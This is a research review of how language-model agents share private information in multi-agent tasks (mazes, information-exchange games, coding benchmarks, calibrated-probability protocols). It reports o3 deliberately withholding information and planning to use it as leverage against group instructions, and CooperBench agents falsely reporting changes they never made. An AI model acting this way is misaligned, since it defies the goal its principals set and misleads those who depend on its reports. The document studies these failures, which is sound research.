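OpenAI's o3 is among the better partners in the mazes, but it did badly in a game where agents lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in a group and divided 100 pieces of information among them. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces. A public directory showed who held what. Agents could request and send any number of pieces for free, and a sender kept its own copy. The researchers told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue.

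A simple program completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds by asking for everything it needed, sending whatever others requested and submitting finished tasks immediately. Groups of o3 agents reached 17% of that total, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%, Claude Sonnet 4 65% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%. Across the eight models, performance had almost no correlation with a common measure of general capability (r = 0.16). But eight models are too few to reliably detect a moderate correlation, since only one above about 0.7 would be statistically significant.

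To find out what was going wrong, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the automated side answered every request truthfully, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could ask for information and finish tasks. When the automated side made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15%. Its written reasoning suggests that it withheld information deliberately. About 39% of o3's recorded thoughts included plans to hold information back or use it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. A small bonus for each piece of information sent almost tripled o3's output.

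The evidence of withholding is weaker for o3-mini. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game, but its output fell from 50% to 17% of the maximum when the system made the requests automatically. An unwillingness to share doesn't explain this drop. The agents may have struggled with the larger number of requests or treated automatic ones differently.

These results show that a capable model may have information its partner needs and still not send it. They are weaker evidence against the idea that the ability to communicate improves with capability. In the mazes, an agent that withholds its half of the map also hinders its own progress, while in this game it can withhold information and still be rewarded for its own tasks. That may be why o3 did so much better in the mazes. If so, greater capability could remove misunderstandings without making agents more willing to share information.

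Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* that a strong single agent has little to gain from a team. This differs from the view discussed here, that strong models learn to work in a team. They compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, and the best predictor of whether a team would help was how well the single agent already did. In the earlier version of the paper, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), extra agents tended to make results worse once the single agent's success rate exceeded about 45%. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

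The effect depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, where agents could research different questions in parallel, the best type of team did 81% better than the single agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe took a single step and every agent could already see the inventory.

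Teams in Kim and colleagues' experiments may have done worse than a single agent for reasons other than poor communication. Kim and colleagues held the total computing budget constant, so each team member had less computing to use than the single agent, which also always had access to the whole task. The 70% loss came from teams whose members didn't communicate at all, so poor communication between them can't have caused it. These results are a good reason not to split up work that one model can do, but they don't measure how well models share private information.

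Kim and colleagues call their threshold a practical rule for choosing a system, not a universal principle. They checked it on two benchmarks for programming and command-line work, where it correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of configurations. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested the idea on customer-service tasks. With the simulated user held fixed, a single agent was the better choice at every capability level, including those where the rule predicts a team would help. However, the team was at a disadvantage because its planner couldn't see the specifications of the tools it gave instructions about.

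### Measurements from late 2026

As of early December 2026, no published study or system card (the report a developer issues with a new model) appears to have repeated the original maze test on the latest models. Shi and colleagues returned to mazes in October, with agents that see different parts of the same map. But their agents exchange messages and then produce a final action, so the results can't substitute for a test in which two agents must agree on every step. Nobody knows how a model such as GPT-6 Astra would do with a copy of itself on mazes large enough to be difficult.

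System cards rarely cover the subject. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published in August 2026, criticizes current evaluations for not measuring what models can do in groups, and names Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 as an exception.

Other tests still find a large gap. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) built tasks from contracts, company filings, medical papers and software, and identified the few facts needed to decide each one. Spreading those facts across a team lowered the success rate by an average of 22.9 percentage points, compared with giving them all to one model. The tasks were solvable, since GPT-5.5 had solved each one at least once with all the facts. The average, taken over eight models and 12 collections of documents, shows that the problem extends beyond mazes, but not whether the strongest models had less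 of it.

Results from teams of programming agents weakly suggest that messaging hurts weaker models more. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) added a messaging tool to teams running Sol, Terra or Luna, listed from strongest to weakest. Sol wrote more than three times as much text to its teammates as Luna. Messaging made no clear difference to the results of Sol and Terra teams, but Luna teams scored 4.4 to 7.1 points lower with it. Most messages were progress reports to a lead agent that would receive each worker's result anyway, so the stronger models avoided a drop in score but gained little from the conversation.

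A model can pool private facts well without being one of the strongest. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) tested groups of four agents running the mid-sized Qwen3.8-27B. Each agent held part of the evidence, and the facts they all had pointed to the wrong answer, much as in Anthropic's test. When instructed to forward their evidence to each other, the groups were more accurate than a single agent with all the facts and the same computing budget. Groups that debated the answer usually did better than a simple vote, but they needed another round and a hint that the facts were divided to beat that single agent. The test items differ from Anthropic's, so the scores aren't comparable, but the same model did much better or worse depending on what it was instructed to send.

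## The view that the fault lies in the channel between the agents

On this view, agents do badly together because free conversation is a poor way to pool evidence. A message in ordinary language can be long, vague or ambiguous, and the receiving agent has to work out which parts matter. Shi and colleagues, who have agents exchange probabilities, make the most detailed case for this view.

### Fixed protocols

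Designers of software agents were prescribing message formats long before language models. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language of 1993, gave each message a label for its purpose, such as "ask-if", "tell" or "reply", and separate fields for the content and the receiver. In 2000 a standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), defined each kind of message by what the sender must believe or intend before sending it and what should be true afterwards. According to *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh and colleagues, 2025), KQML suffered because its labels had no formal definition, while FIPA's language was so complex that few projects outside universities and defence adopted it. In a 1998 review quoted by Davidson and colleagues, Munindar Singh complained that agents from different vendors, or even different research projects,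 still couldn't communicate.

The best-known current standards do less to define what messages mean. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), launched in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), launched in April 2025, connects agents to each other. IBM's competing protocol merged into A2A that August, and A2A's first stable version was released in March 2026. More than 150 organisations now support A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

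*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that A2A standardises four things: a card describing what an agent can do and how to reach it, a task with a status, the messages, and whatever the task produces. A message may be ordinary text, and neither agent can see the other's tools, memory or plan. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) describes this as a trade-off in which the new protocols give up formal meaning and rely on a language model to interpret what it receives. The two grok-3 agents that confused rows with columns could have sent the same messages over A2A and walked into the same wall.

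Davidson and colleagues have two objections to relying on fixed protocols. Nobody can define one in advance for every situation agents will meet, and nobody can force agents with different owners to follow it. The growth of A2A weakens the second objection, since companies adopt a shared standard voluntarily when it saves them work. But A2A leaves the content of messages open, so its success doesn't answer the first objection.

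### Calibrated probabilities

Shi and colleagues propose a narrow message that could still suit many tasks. An agent sends a probability for each possible action, such as 70% for moving right and 30% for moving down, instead of naming only the action it prefers. If the probabilities are reliable, the partner can tell how strongly the agent favors each action.

Reliable here means calibrated: when an agent gives actions a 70% chance of being right, 70% of them should be right. In a conversation this isn't enough. Suppose Alice gives an action 70% in 100 cases, and it is right in 70 of them. In half of these cases Bob had just said 90%, and the action was right 40 times out of 50. In the other half he had said 50%, and it was right 30 times out of 50. Alice's numbers are calibrated overall, but anyone who had heard both agents could do better by saying 80% in the first group and 60% in the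 second.

Conversation calibration rules this out. It requires each agent's probabilities to match the frequencies even after we sort the cases by what the partner said last. If p_k is the message in round k, the two conditions are:

```
Calibration:               P(a is right | p_k)          = p_k(a)
Conversation calibration:  P(a is right | p_k, p_(k-1)) = p_k(a)
```

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) introduced conversation calibration for cases such as a doctor and a diagnostic model exchanging estimates about a patient. Earlier theorems, beginning with Robert Aumann's in 1976, showed that two perfectly rational people with the same starting beliefs must end up agreeing if they keep exchanging opinions. Doctors and neural networks can't be expected to be perfectly rational, but conversation calibration is a weaker requirement that a standard algorithm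 can enforce.

Collina and colleagues prove that two parties who meet the condition will come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds, in all but a fraction δ of conversations. Getting within 0.1 in 90% of conversations could therefore take 1,000 rounds in the worst case. They also prove that parties who exchange only their preferred actions can reach agreement under a similar condition, with a smaller maximum number of rounds. Both results concern agreement, which two agents can reach without having pooled what they know.

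### Chained parities

Shi and colleagues show the difference with an artificial task. A program draws a string of bits, each +1 or −1 with equal chance. Alice sees the first, third, fifth and so on, and Bob sees the rest. They must choose between action 1 and action 0. Write S_j for the product of the first j bits. The probability that action 1 is right is then

```
p* = 1/2 + α_1·S_1 + α_2·S_2 + ... + α_K·S_K
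```

where the α's are fixed positive weights that add up to less than a half. Every product after the first depends on bits from both agents, so neither can work out p* alone.

If three bits are +1, −1 and +1, with weights 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, the products are +1, −1 and −1. This gives p* = 0.50 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.45, so action 0 is slightly better.

Alice speaks first. She knows the first and third bits, but the second and third products both depend on Bob's bit, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so those terms average to zero. She says 0.70. Bob can tell that the first bit is +1, because otherwise she would have said 0.30. His own bit makes the second product −1, so he says 0.55. Alice knows that Bob would have said 0.85 if his bit had been +1, so it must be −1. She can now compute the third product and says 0.45, the right answer.

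| Round | Speaker | Message when they exchange probabilities | Message when they exchange actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 0.70 | action 1 |
| 2 | Bob | 0.55 | action 1 |
| 3 | Alice | 0.45 | action 1 |

When they exchange only actions, Alice recommends action 1 and Bob again works out 0.55, so he recommends action 1 too. Alice learns nothing from this, because he would have recommended it with either bit. She stays at 0.70 and recommends action 1 again. They agree from the second message on, and more rounds would not help.

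Shi and colleagues prove both results for strings of any length. Agents that send probabilities pool all the evidence, one bit per round, if no two combinations of products give the same sum. When they send actions, every message just repeats the first bit if the first weight is larger than the second. Shi and colleagues also trained small transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, on strings of 30 bits. Over five rounds, errors fell with probabilities and stopped falling with actions, consistent with the theory.

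With the three weights above, a pair that exchanges actions makes the worse choice in a quarter of all cases. This lowers accuracy only slightly, because these cases are nearly toss-ups and the worse action is still right 45% of the time. Over all cases, the pair is right 70% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a pair with full information.

The conversation stalls because every message has to recommend an action, not because the messages are short. Each action carries one bit, and three one-bit messages would be enough if each agent sent the next bit of the string. The theorems therefore give a reason to send probabilities rather than recommendations, but no reason to send probabilities rather than the evidence itself. Shi and colleagues have in mind larger tasks in which agents can't send everything they see.

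### Overconfidence and deference

The theory assumes that agents report their probabilities honestly and accurately, which language models often don't. Shi and colleagues consider models that are overconfident, so that their probabilities are too extreme, and models that defer to the last speaker regardless of their own evidence. Other research gives reason to expect such deference. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reviews studies of debates between agents, in which some agents gave up correct answers under peer pressure and groups reached consensus too early.

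Shi and colleagues combine the two errors in one formula:

```
report = 1/2 + c·(p_k − 1/2) + λ·(p_(k-1) − 1/2)
```

Here p_k is the probability the agent should report and p_(k-1) is the partner's last message. An accurate agent has c = 1 and λ = 0. An overconfident agent has c above 1, so with c = 1.4 it reports 0.78 when it should report 0.70. An agent that defers to its partner has a positive λ. If Alice has said 0.70 and Bob should say 0.55, a λ of 0.5 raises his report to 0.65.

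A large enough distortion can lead the partner to the wrong conclusion. Suppose Bob gives too little weight to his own evidence (c = 0.8) and a lot to Alice's message (λ = 0.9). In the worked case he now reports 0.72. Alice expects to hear either 0.55 or 0.85, so she takes the nearer value, 0.85, and concludes that Bob's bit is +1. She then calculates 0.95 for action 1, when the true figure is 0.45, so she would have done better to ignore him.

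Someone with records of earlier conversations could repair this. In those where Alice said 0.70 and Bob then said 0.72, action 1 was right 55% of the time, so they would only need to replace Bob's 0.72 with 0.55 before Alice sees it. An agent's own report is enough to make this correction if the agent is only overconfident, but if it also defers to its partner, we need the partner's previous message too, because the same report can mean different things depending on that message.

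Shi and colleagues turn this into an algorithm:

1. Collect a set of cases in which the right action is known.
2. Have the first agent state its probabilities for every case.
3. Train a small network to turn these into better probabilities. Score it with a strictly proper loss, a rule under which the best expected score comes only from giving the true probabilities.
4. Pass the corrected probabilities to the second agent, which combines them with its own information and states new ones.
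5. Train another small network to correct those. This one takes both the new report and the corrected message before it.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, with the agents taking turns, until the last round. Then keep all the networks fixed and use them on new cases.

The language models themselves don't change, and the correcting networks never see the task. They see only probabilities.

The method needs cases with known answers and a list of possible actions that both agents accept, so Davidson and colleagues' objections to fixed protocols also apply to it. Two companies whose agents had never interacted would first have to agree on the list and run a few hundred practice conversations.

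### The maze tests

Shi and colleagues then tried probabilities on six-by-six mazes like those of the original experiment, but with different rules. Each maze had only one correct route. The agents held a separate four-round conversation about every move, and the last speaker's top choice became the move. One wrong move ended the run, even if it led to an open cell.

Shi and colleagues began with small transformers trained on about two million examples of moves. Pairs solved more mazes with each round when they exchanged probabilities, but not when they exchanged actions. In one difficult position, the first agent assigned 49% to moving right and 39% to moving down, which was correct. Its partner assigned 89% to down, and by the fourth round the probability of down had risen to 99%. Such positions seem unusual, since two rounds were enough for every other move in the two mazes the paper prints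 because one of the agents could determine the next move with certainty.

Deliberately distorting the transformers' reports caused success to collapse, and the decline worsened with every round. Correcting for both the current report and the previous message restored success almost completely.

The main tests used GPT-5 and three smaller OpenAI models: GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-4.1-mini. The correcting networks learned from 100 mazes, and each pair of agents then attempted 30 other mazes ten times each. Each agent saw its own half-map, the moves so far and its partner's latest message. In one version, the message averaged ten separate answers from the same model to show how often it would choose each move. In another, it was the partner's full response in ordinary language.

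| Comparison | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities against actions | slightly better | similar or worse | similar or worse | similar or worse |
| Corrected against stated probabilities, after four rounds | at least double | at least double | at least double | at least double |
| Average of ten answers against stated probabilities | better | about the same | not reported | not reported |
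| Success with unrestricted messages | near zero | near zero | not reported | not reported |

Asking models for probabilities was of little use by itself. Correcting the probabilities helped all four models and brought their stated confidence closer to how often they were right. For GPT-4.1-mini, averaging ten answers did about as well as the correction but required ten times as many model calls.

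The result for unrestricted messages is the most striking, because GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole map. Shi and colleagues conclude that more information doesn't necessarily help and that probabilities can work better than free conversation, especially when long messages are hard to use.

### What the correction learned

Every maze had its start in the top left corner and its goal in the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. A correcting network could therefore raise the score simply by learning to treat "up" and "left" as likely errors.

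Shi and colleagues tested this with a crude rule. Whenever a model's top choice was up or left, they replaced its probabilities with 50% for down and 50% for right. For GPT-5.4-nano, the rule worked about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better than the rule after several rounds. So much of GPT-5.4-nano's gain from the trained correction probably came from favoring moves down and right, which suits these mazes but has nothing to do with communication.

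The regularity can't explain everything, since an agent that tossed a coin to choose between down and right would finish a ten-move maze about once in a thousand attempts. The models' reports must have contributed something, but it is less clear whether their partners used them. The correction changes the last speaker's answer as well as the messages, so it could raise the score even if neither agent used the other's messages. Shi and colleagues report no test that corrected only the final answer, which would separate the two effects.

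"At least double" also needs careful interpretation, because small differences in accuracy per move compound over a whole maze. The shortest possible route takes ten moves. If a pair is equally accurate on every move, raising that accuracy from just 79% to 85% doubles its success rate from about 10% to 20%.

Even with the correction, the language models solved far fewer mazes than the small transformers. Shi and colleagues give three reasons: the models had no training on mazes like these, the correction can't supply facts about a maze that the messages leave out, and a model may be unable to use a probability it receives. There is some evidence for the last reason from an older model, Llama-3.1-70B. When it judged an opponent's hand in a card game, it changed its beliefs by three to six times too much, and the changes had almost no relation to the strength of the evidence (*Miscalibrated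 Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*).

### Whether free conversation was at fault

The near-zero scores for unrestricted messages are weaker evidence against conversation than they look, because pairs of gpt-4.1-mini had already solved only 1% of the mazes in the original experiment. GPT-5 would have been a more informative test, since its pairs solved 97% of the original mazes in free conversation, which shows that the channel can work. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5 with actions and probabilities but report no results for it with unrestricted messages.

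The conversations were also more restricted than the original ones. Each agent received only its partner's latest response, while the agents of Davidson and colleagues could read the whole dialogue. An agent could therefore lose access to a map that its partner had described two messages earlier. GPT-4.1-mini's message was its own reasoning, which it hadn't written for a partner. GPT-5.4-nano was instructed to say what it wanted to communicate, but it had to choose a move in the same response. The prompt again included an instruction for both models to hurry.

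All the models also had a limit of 2,048 reasoning tokens. This probably hurt performance most when messages were unrestricted, because merging a described half-map with one's own takes more reasoning than reading four probabilities. In the lookup test by Chu and Shen, a higher limit was enough to remove the last few errors. Shi and colleagues don't report maze results with a higher limit.

The comparison with a single model is also incomplete. GPT-5.4-nano got its high solo score when it could see the whole map, and there is no score for it working alone with both half-maps. About a third of the models in the original experiment did significantly worse when they had to merge the halves themselves. Difficulty with merging may explain some of GPT-5.4-nano's trouble.

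### When probabilities leave out the evidence

Chu and Shen examine when agents can send each other just probabilities and when they have to send facts. Probabilities are enough if each agent's evidence bears on the answer separately. In one of their tasks, three agents each read a sensor that is right 70% of the time. If all three sensors indicate a fault and there is no other evidence, each agent reports 70%. Multiplying their odds gives the correct joint probability, about 93%. If the agents also share some evidence, all three reports include it, so we have to divide by its odds twice to count it once. Two Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, reported the right individual probabilities, and this calculation gave the exact answer for every pattern of readings.

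Exchanging probabilities fails when the facts matter only in combination. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. Whatever each agent has seen, it correctly reports a 50% chance that the two match. These reports are perfectly calibrated, and even conversation-calibrated, but they contain no information. The agents agree immediately, and further exchanges would never tell them whether the connectors match. Chained parities avoid this problem because the first bit has its own weight, so Alice's probability always reveals that bit.

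In a fuller version of the connector task, the product also had to meet requirements for capacity and temperature. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, both for the two Qwen models and for Google's Gemma-4-E4B. That is about as good as always answering "no", since only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible. A model got all 60 right when a fixed rule forwarded the specifications themselves to it.

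Chu and Shen also found that how agents write facts can matter as much as whether they send facts or probabilities. In versions of the lookup test with only 16 or 64 entries, the agent with the table didn't know which entry its partner needed, and messages were limited to 64 tokens. When a program listed the entries one by one, not all of them fitted, and both Qwen models answered correctly in 74 of 100 cases. When it packed the table into a compact code, all the entries fitted, and Qwen3.5-27B answered correctly in all 50 cases tried.

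This supports the channel view better than the mazes do, because the model and the length limit stayed the same and only the format changed. But a program chose the format here, whereas in free conversation the agent chooses what to send. It can send its whole map, as o3 did without being told to, or a set of probabilities, or a compact code. A restricted channel can help by making that choice for the agent. If a model does badly in free conversation because it chooses poorly, the fault is at least partly in the model, and knowing what to send is a large part of communicating on the separate-skill view.

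## Whether agents fail to say enough or fail to use what they are told

When a pair of agents fails, one agent may not have shared facts the other needed, or the other may have received them and not used them. These failures need different remedies. A prompt or a training reward might give agents that say too little a reason to say more. Agents that receive the facts but don't combine them may need more time to reason, or messages that are easier to work with.

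The difference also matters for the three explanations of the gap. Combining facts is close to ordinary reasoning, so any trouble with it could well disappear in stronger models. Judging what a partner needs to hear is further from what training on correct answers rewards. The channel explanation fits both failures, since a better message format could carry more facts and make them easier to use.

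A single run can contain both failures. One of the two grok-3 agents that mixed up rows and columns never said which number was the row. When its partner's objection revealed the mistake, the agent drew the wrong conclusion.

### Grounding in the maze dialogues

Much of the evidence that agents say too little comes from the annotated maze transcripts. Davidson and colleagues had gpt-4.1 and gemini-2.5-flash read 50 runs from each of 53 pairings, which involved 13 models ranging from gpt-5 and grok-4 down to gpt-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The annotating models noted whether each agent did three things: settle where the start and goal were, share its map, and try to merge the two maps. Each of these earns a point, so a pair can earn six. The pair earns two more points if it merged the maps at the outset, or one if it merged them bit by bit. Dividing by eight gives a grounding score between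 0 and 1:

```
grounding score = (points for one agent + points for the other + timing) / 8
```

Two agents that agree on the start and goal and share their maps, but never merge them, score 4/8 = 0.5.

Pairings with higher grounding scores also got further through the mazes. The correlation with the weighted outcome was 0.69, so grounding statistically accounts for about half of the variation between pairings. Part of this correlation arises because stronger models do better on both measures. Davidson and colleagues controlled for the models' strength and family, route length and message length, and still estimated that a pair with a perfect grounding score would have a weighted outcome 0.30 higher than a pair with a score of zero.

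Planning ahead seems to help only once the agents have shared their maps. Among pairs with no grounding, those that planned more than three moves ahead did no better than those that looked only at the next few cells (the estimated difference was −0.04, indistinguishable from zero). At full grounding, planning ahead was associated with a gain of about 0.24. This makes sense because an agent that hasn't heard about its partner's half of the maze can only guess what is in the cells it can't see.

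Davidson and colleagues call the analysis observational because they never made an agent share its map to see whether the result changed. Agents that share their maps may also be better at tracking the marker, for example, and that skill could be what helps them. The same models annotated both grounding and planning, so their misreadings could have skewed both in the same direction. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the analysis with only gemini-2.5-flash's annotations, every link kept its direction, but the average gain from planning ahead fell from 0.17 to 0.09.

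Another limitation of the score is that half of its eight points are for merging the maps, which is a way of using what a partner has said. A low score can therefore mean that the agents said too little, did nothing with what they heard, or both.

The opening messages are clearer evidence that agents share too little. In the examples that Davidson and colleagues print, o3's message gives its whole map, fixes the starting position and proposes what to do next, while gpt-4.1-mini's message doesn't include the starting position or a way to name cells. Many of the smaller models, including gpt-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, tended not to share their maps and requested information one step at a time. O3 also shared less in a conversation that gpt-4.1-mini opened, where it partly copied its partner's style and no longer described its whole map.

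How much an agent needs to say depends on its partner. Gemini-2.5-pro often writes short messages, and two copies of it still averaged 0.84. When it opened a conversation with the much weaker gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the pair averaged only 0.54. Gemini-2.5-flash, which is weaker than gemini-2.5-pro but writes more, reached 0.71 with the same partner. The two models differ in other ways too, but the weaker one's better result is fairly good evidence that gemini-2.5-pro's short messages lowered its score with gemini-2.5-flash-lite.

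### Facts that nobody mentions

Agents may also fail to mention a fact because they don't see why it matters. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested this with 65 group decisions in which the shared facts favour a wrong option. Anthropic later used the same kind of decision.

In one task, four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency. They all know that a bridge leads to West City, where hotels are ready with supplies. One agent also knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact is alarming alone, but together they rule out the bridge. An agent that knows about the water level but not the dam has little reason to mention the level, and its partners have little reason to ask about it.

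Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, with 67% in groups and 98% alone. Li and colleagues conclude that agents can combine facts once someone discloses them, but don't consider what others might know but haven't said. The agents instead settle early on the option the shared facts support.

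People have the same difficulty. On three of the tasks, human groups got 39% right after discussion, compared with 60% for people who had all the facts. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents got 23% right, compared with 73% with all the facts. The models' drop may be so large partly because nobody told the agents that their facts might differ. In the mazes, by contrast, every agent knew that its partner could see cells it couldn't.

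### CooperBench

Programming tasks provide more evidence that agents fail to use what they are told. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks drawn from 12 open-source code libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same code and could read only its own feature's description. The features were compatible, but adding them usually meant changing the same or related parts of the code. In 77% of the tasks, even the expert-written reference solutions conflicted when merged.

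The agents worked on separate branches, which are copies of the code that developers merge later. Neither agent could see the other's branch, but they could message each other at any time. A message appeared in the partner's input at its next step. When both agents had finished, a program merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. The pair succeeded only if the merged code passed every test. In the solo baseline, one agent added both features.

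| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6% | 5% | 3% |

Khatua and colleagues round the result for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 25% and describe it as about half the solo rate. By their counts, success fell by 42% for GPT-5 and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 relative to the solo rate. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

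Surprisingly, taking the messages away made no significant difference for any model. The agents used up to a fifth of their steps to communicate, split about evenly between plans, questions and updates. For most of the models, the messages clearly reduced merge conflicts, which occur when two branches change the same stretch of code and the merging tool can't determine which version to keep. When one of the agents began by sending a plan, 29% of runs had a conflict, compared with 51% otherwise.

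Part of the explanation is how the benchmark merges code. If an ordinary merge fails, it tries keeping both agents' lines, then passes any remaining conflicts to a small model trained to resolve trivial ones. With the ordinary merge alone, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 14% to 20%. The later steps repaired so many conflicts in the runs without messages that this advantage disappeared.

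The program can't repair a disagreement about what the code should do. In one task, each agent had to add an option to a function that sorts items into groups. The first option controlled whether "CA" and "ca" count as different, and the second reversed the order of the groups. The agents exchanged more than 3,000 words in 10 messages, nearly all about which lines each would edit. One agent mentioned that the first option should be off by default. Its partner added both options to its own branch to avoid a conflict, and reported that the first option was on. Neither agent noticed the contradiction, and the task failed.

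Khatua and colleagues present this as a case in which the agents never discussed the values that mattered. But one agent had stated the correct value, so the failure was at least as much that nobody used it. The prompt may also have steered the conversation towards line numbers. The researchers had refined it to reduce common failures, and it told the agents to prevent merge conflicts and share exact line ranges. It didn't tell them to agree on how the features should behave.

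To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned a cause to each:

| Cause | Share of failed runs | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations | 42% | A partner clearly explained its work, and the agent acted as if that work didn't exist |
| Commitments | 32% | An agent didn't do what it had promised, or claimed a change it hadn't made |
| Communication | 26% | An agent left a question unanswered or didn't pass on its plans or progress |

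Failures of expectation are the clearest examples of agents not using what they are told. In one run, an agent warned its partner that adding a certain block of code to both branches would create a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete block, including the first agent's part. The partner's version contained an error and ended up in the merged code.

Broken commitments are a separate problem from saying too little or ignoring what is said. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner received the information it needed and relied on it, but the information was false. Making agents talk more or listen better wouldn't help here unless they could also check each other's claims.

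The percentages are rough, because with only 50 runs the 42% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and choosing a single cause for each failed conversation takes a good deal of judgement. The percentages still suggest that silence was not the main problem for these agents.

### Whether separate branches make the comparison unfair

The agent working alone in CooperBench didn't have to communicate, and it could also see all of its own changes and run the finished code. Neither member of a pair could run the merged version before the test. On real teams, programmers can usually open a colleague's branch, and many merge their work several times a day. Some of the difference between one agent and two may therefore come from the pair's lack of access to each other's code.

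Khatua and colleagues suspect that language models find it especially hard to work with a partner whose changes they can't see. They suggest that training teaches models to look for evidence and resist claims they can't verify, which is sensible with users who may try to mislead them. When agents work on separate branches, an agent that looks for its partner's change won't find it, and may carry on as if the change didn't exist. This could explain the failures of expectation, but they didn't test this hypothesis.

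However, the agents could have described their changes in full. The function header in the example above is only a few lines long, and either agent could have pasted it into a message. In successful runs, agents made up for what they couldn't see by being specific. They named the exact lines each would edit, confirmed the division of work, or offered a choice between two complete plans.

In a comparison added to the COLM 2026 version of their paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. The best models also failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could build its own feature when working alone. The human results show that separate branches don't make the tasks very hard for people. Separate branches may still hurt agents more, since people have practice working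 this way.

Later results from the project suggest that sharing code helps. CooperBench (2026), a report from May, compares a single agent with pairs that shared their code through the version-control system Git. The pairs passed 51% of the tasks and the single agent 56%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Teams with a leader, a shared task list and a common notepad passed 61%. The single agent did better than any model in the January paper, so the agents were probably stronger, which would explain part of the smaller gap. Measuring how much of the original loss came from hiding the branches would require testing the same model with and without shared code.

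### More turns with the same number of tokens

If agents say too little because one message isn't enough, more turns should help, because each agent could find out what its partner doesn't know and choose its next message accordingly. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this by varying the number of turns while keeping the total amount of text the same.

They used five games in which each player has private information that is hard to put into a few words:

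- In the chess game, each player sees one position from the same game, and they must work out which came earlier.
- In an image-question game, each player sees one picture, and the question concerns both.
- In two image-selection games, one with photographs and one with geometric shapes, one player describes an image and the other picks it out of a set.
- In the name game, each player has a list of people, and they must find the one person who is on both lists.

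Each player could write up to 128 tokens in total. With two turns, one player sent a single message and the other answered. With 16 turns, the players alternated, and each had eight messages of up to 16 tokens.

More turns can't hurt an ideal pair, because it can always reproduce the shorter conversation. Suppose Alice has a good 128-token description of her picture. With 16 turns, she can send it in eight pieces, one on each of her turns. Bob can write filler until the last turn, then give the same answer he would have given after reading the description all at once. An ideal pair would use the extra turns for questions only if that helped. If success falls as the number of turns rises, the cause must be how the players handle the conversation.

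Eisenstein and colleagues also define how much interaction a game needs. A game is level-k interactive if k messages of at most n tokens are enough for the answering player to expect a score above a threshold c. Naming the main object in a partner's picture takes one message. Deciding whether Bob's picture contains more beads than Alice's takes two messages, a question from Alice and a number from Bob. The level depends on the players as well as the game, since a better player can fit more into one message.

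The experiments used 1,000 examples of each game with GPT-4o, the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5, and two small models, Gemma3-12B and Qwen-VL8B. Extra turns seldom helped. On the questions about two images, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 61.5% with two turns to 58.8% with 16 when it reasoned before replying. Without reasoning first, its score rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, so conversation may partly have made up for the missing reasoning. In the image-selection games, every model did worse with more turns. Newer Gemini Flash models showed similar trends.

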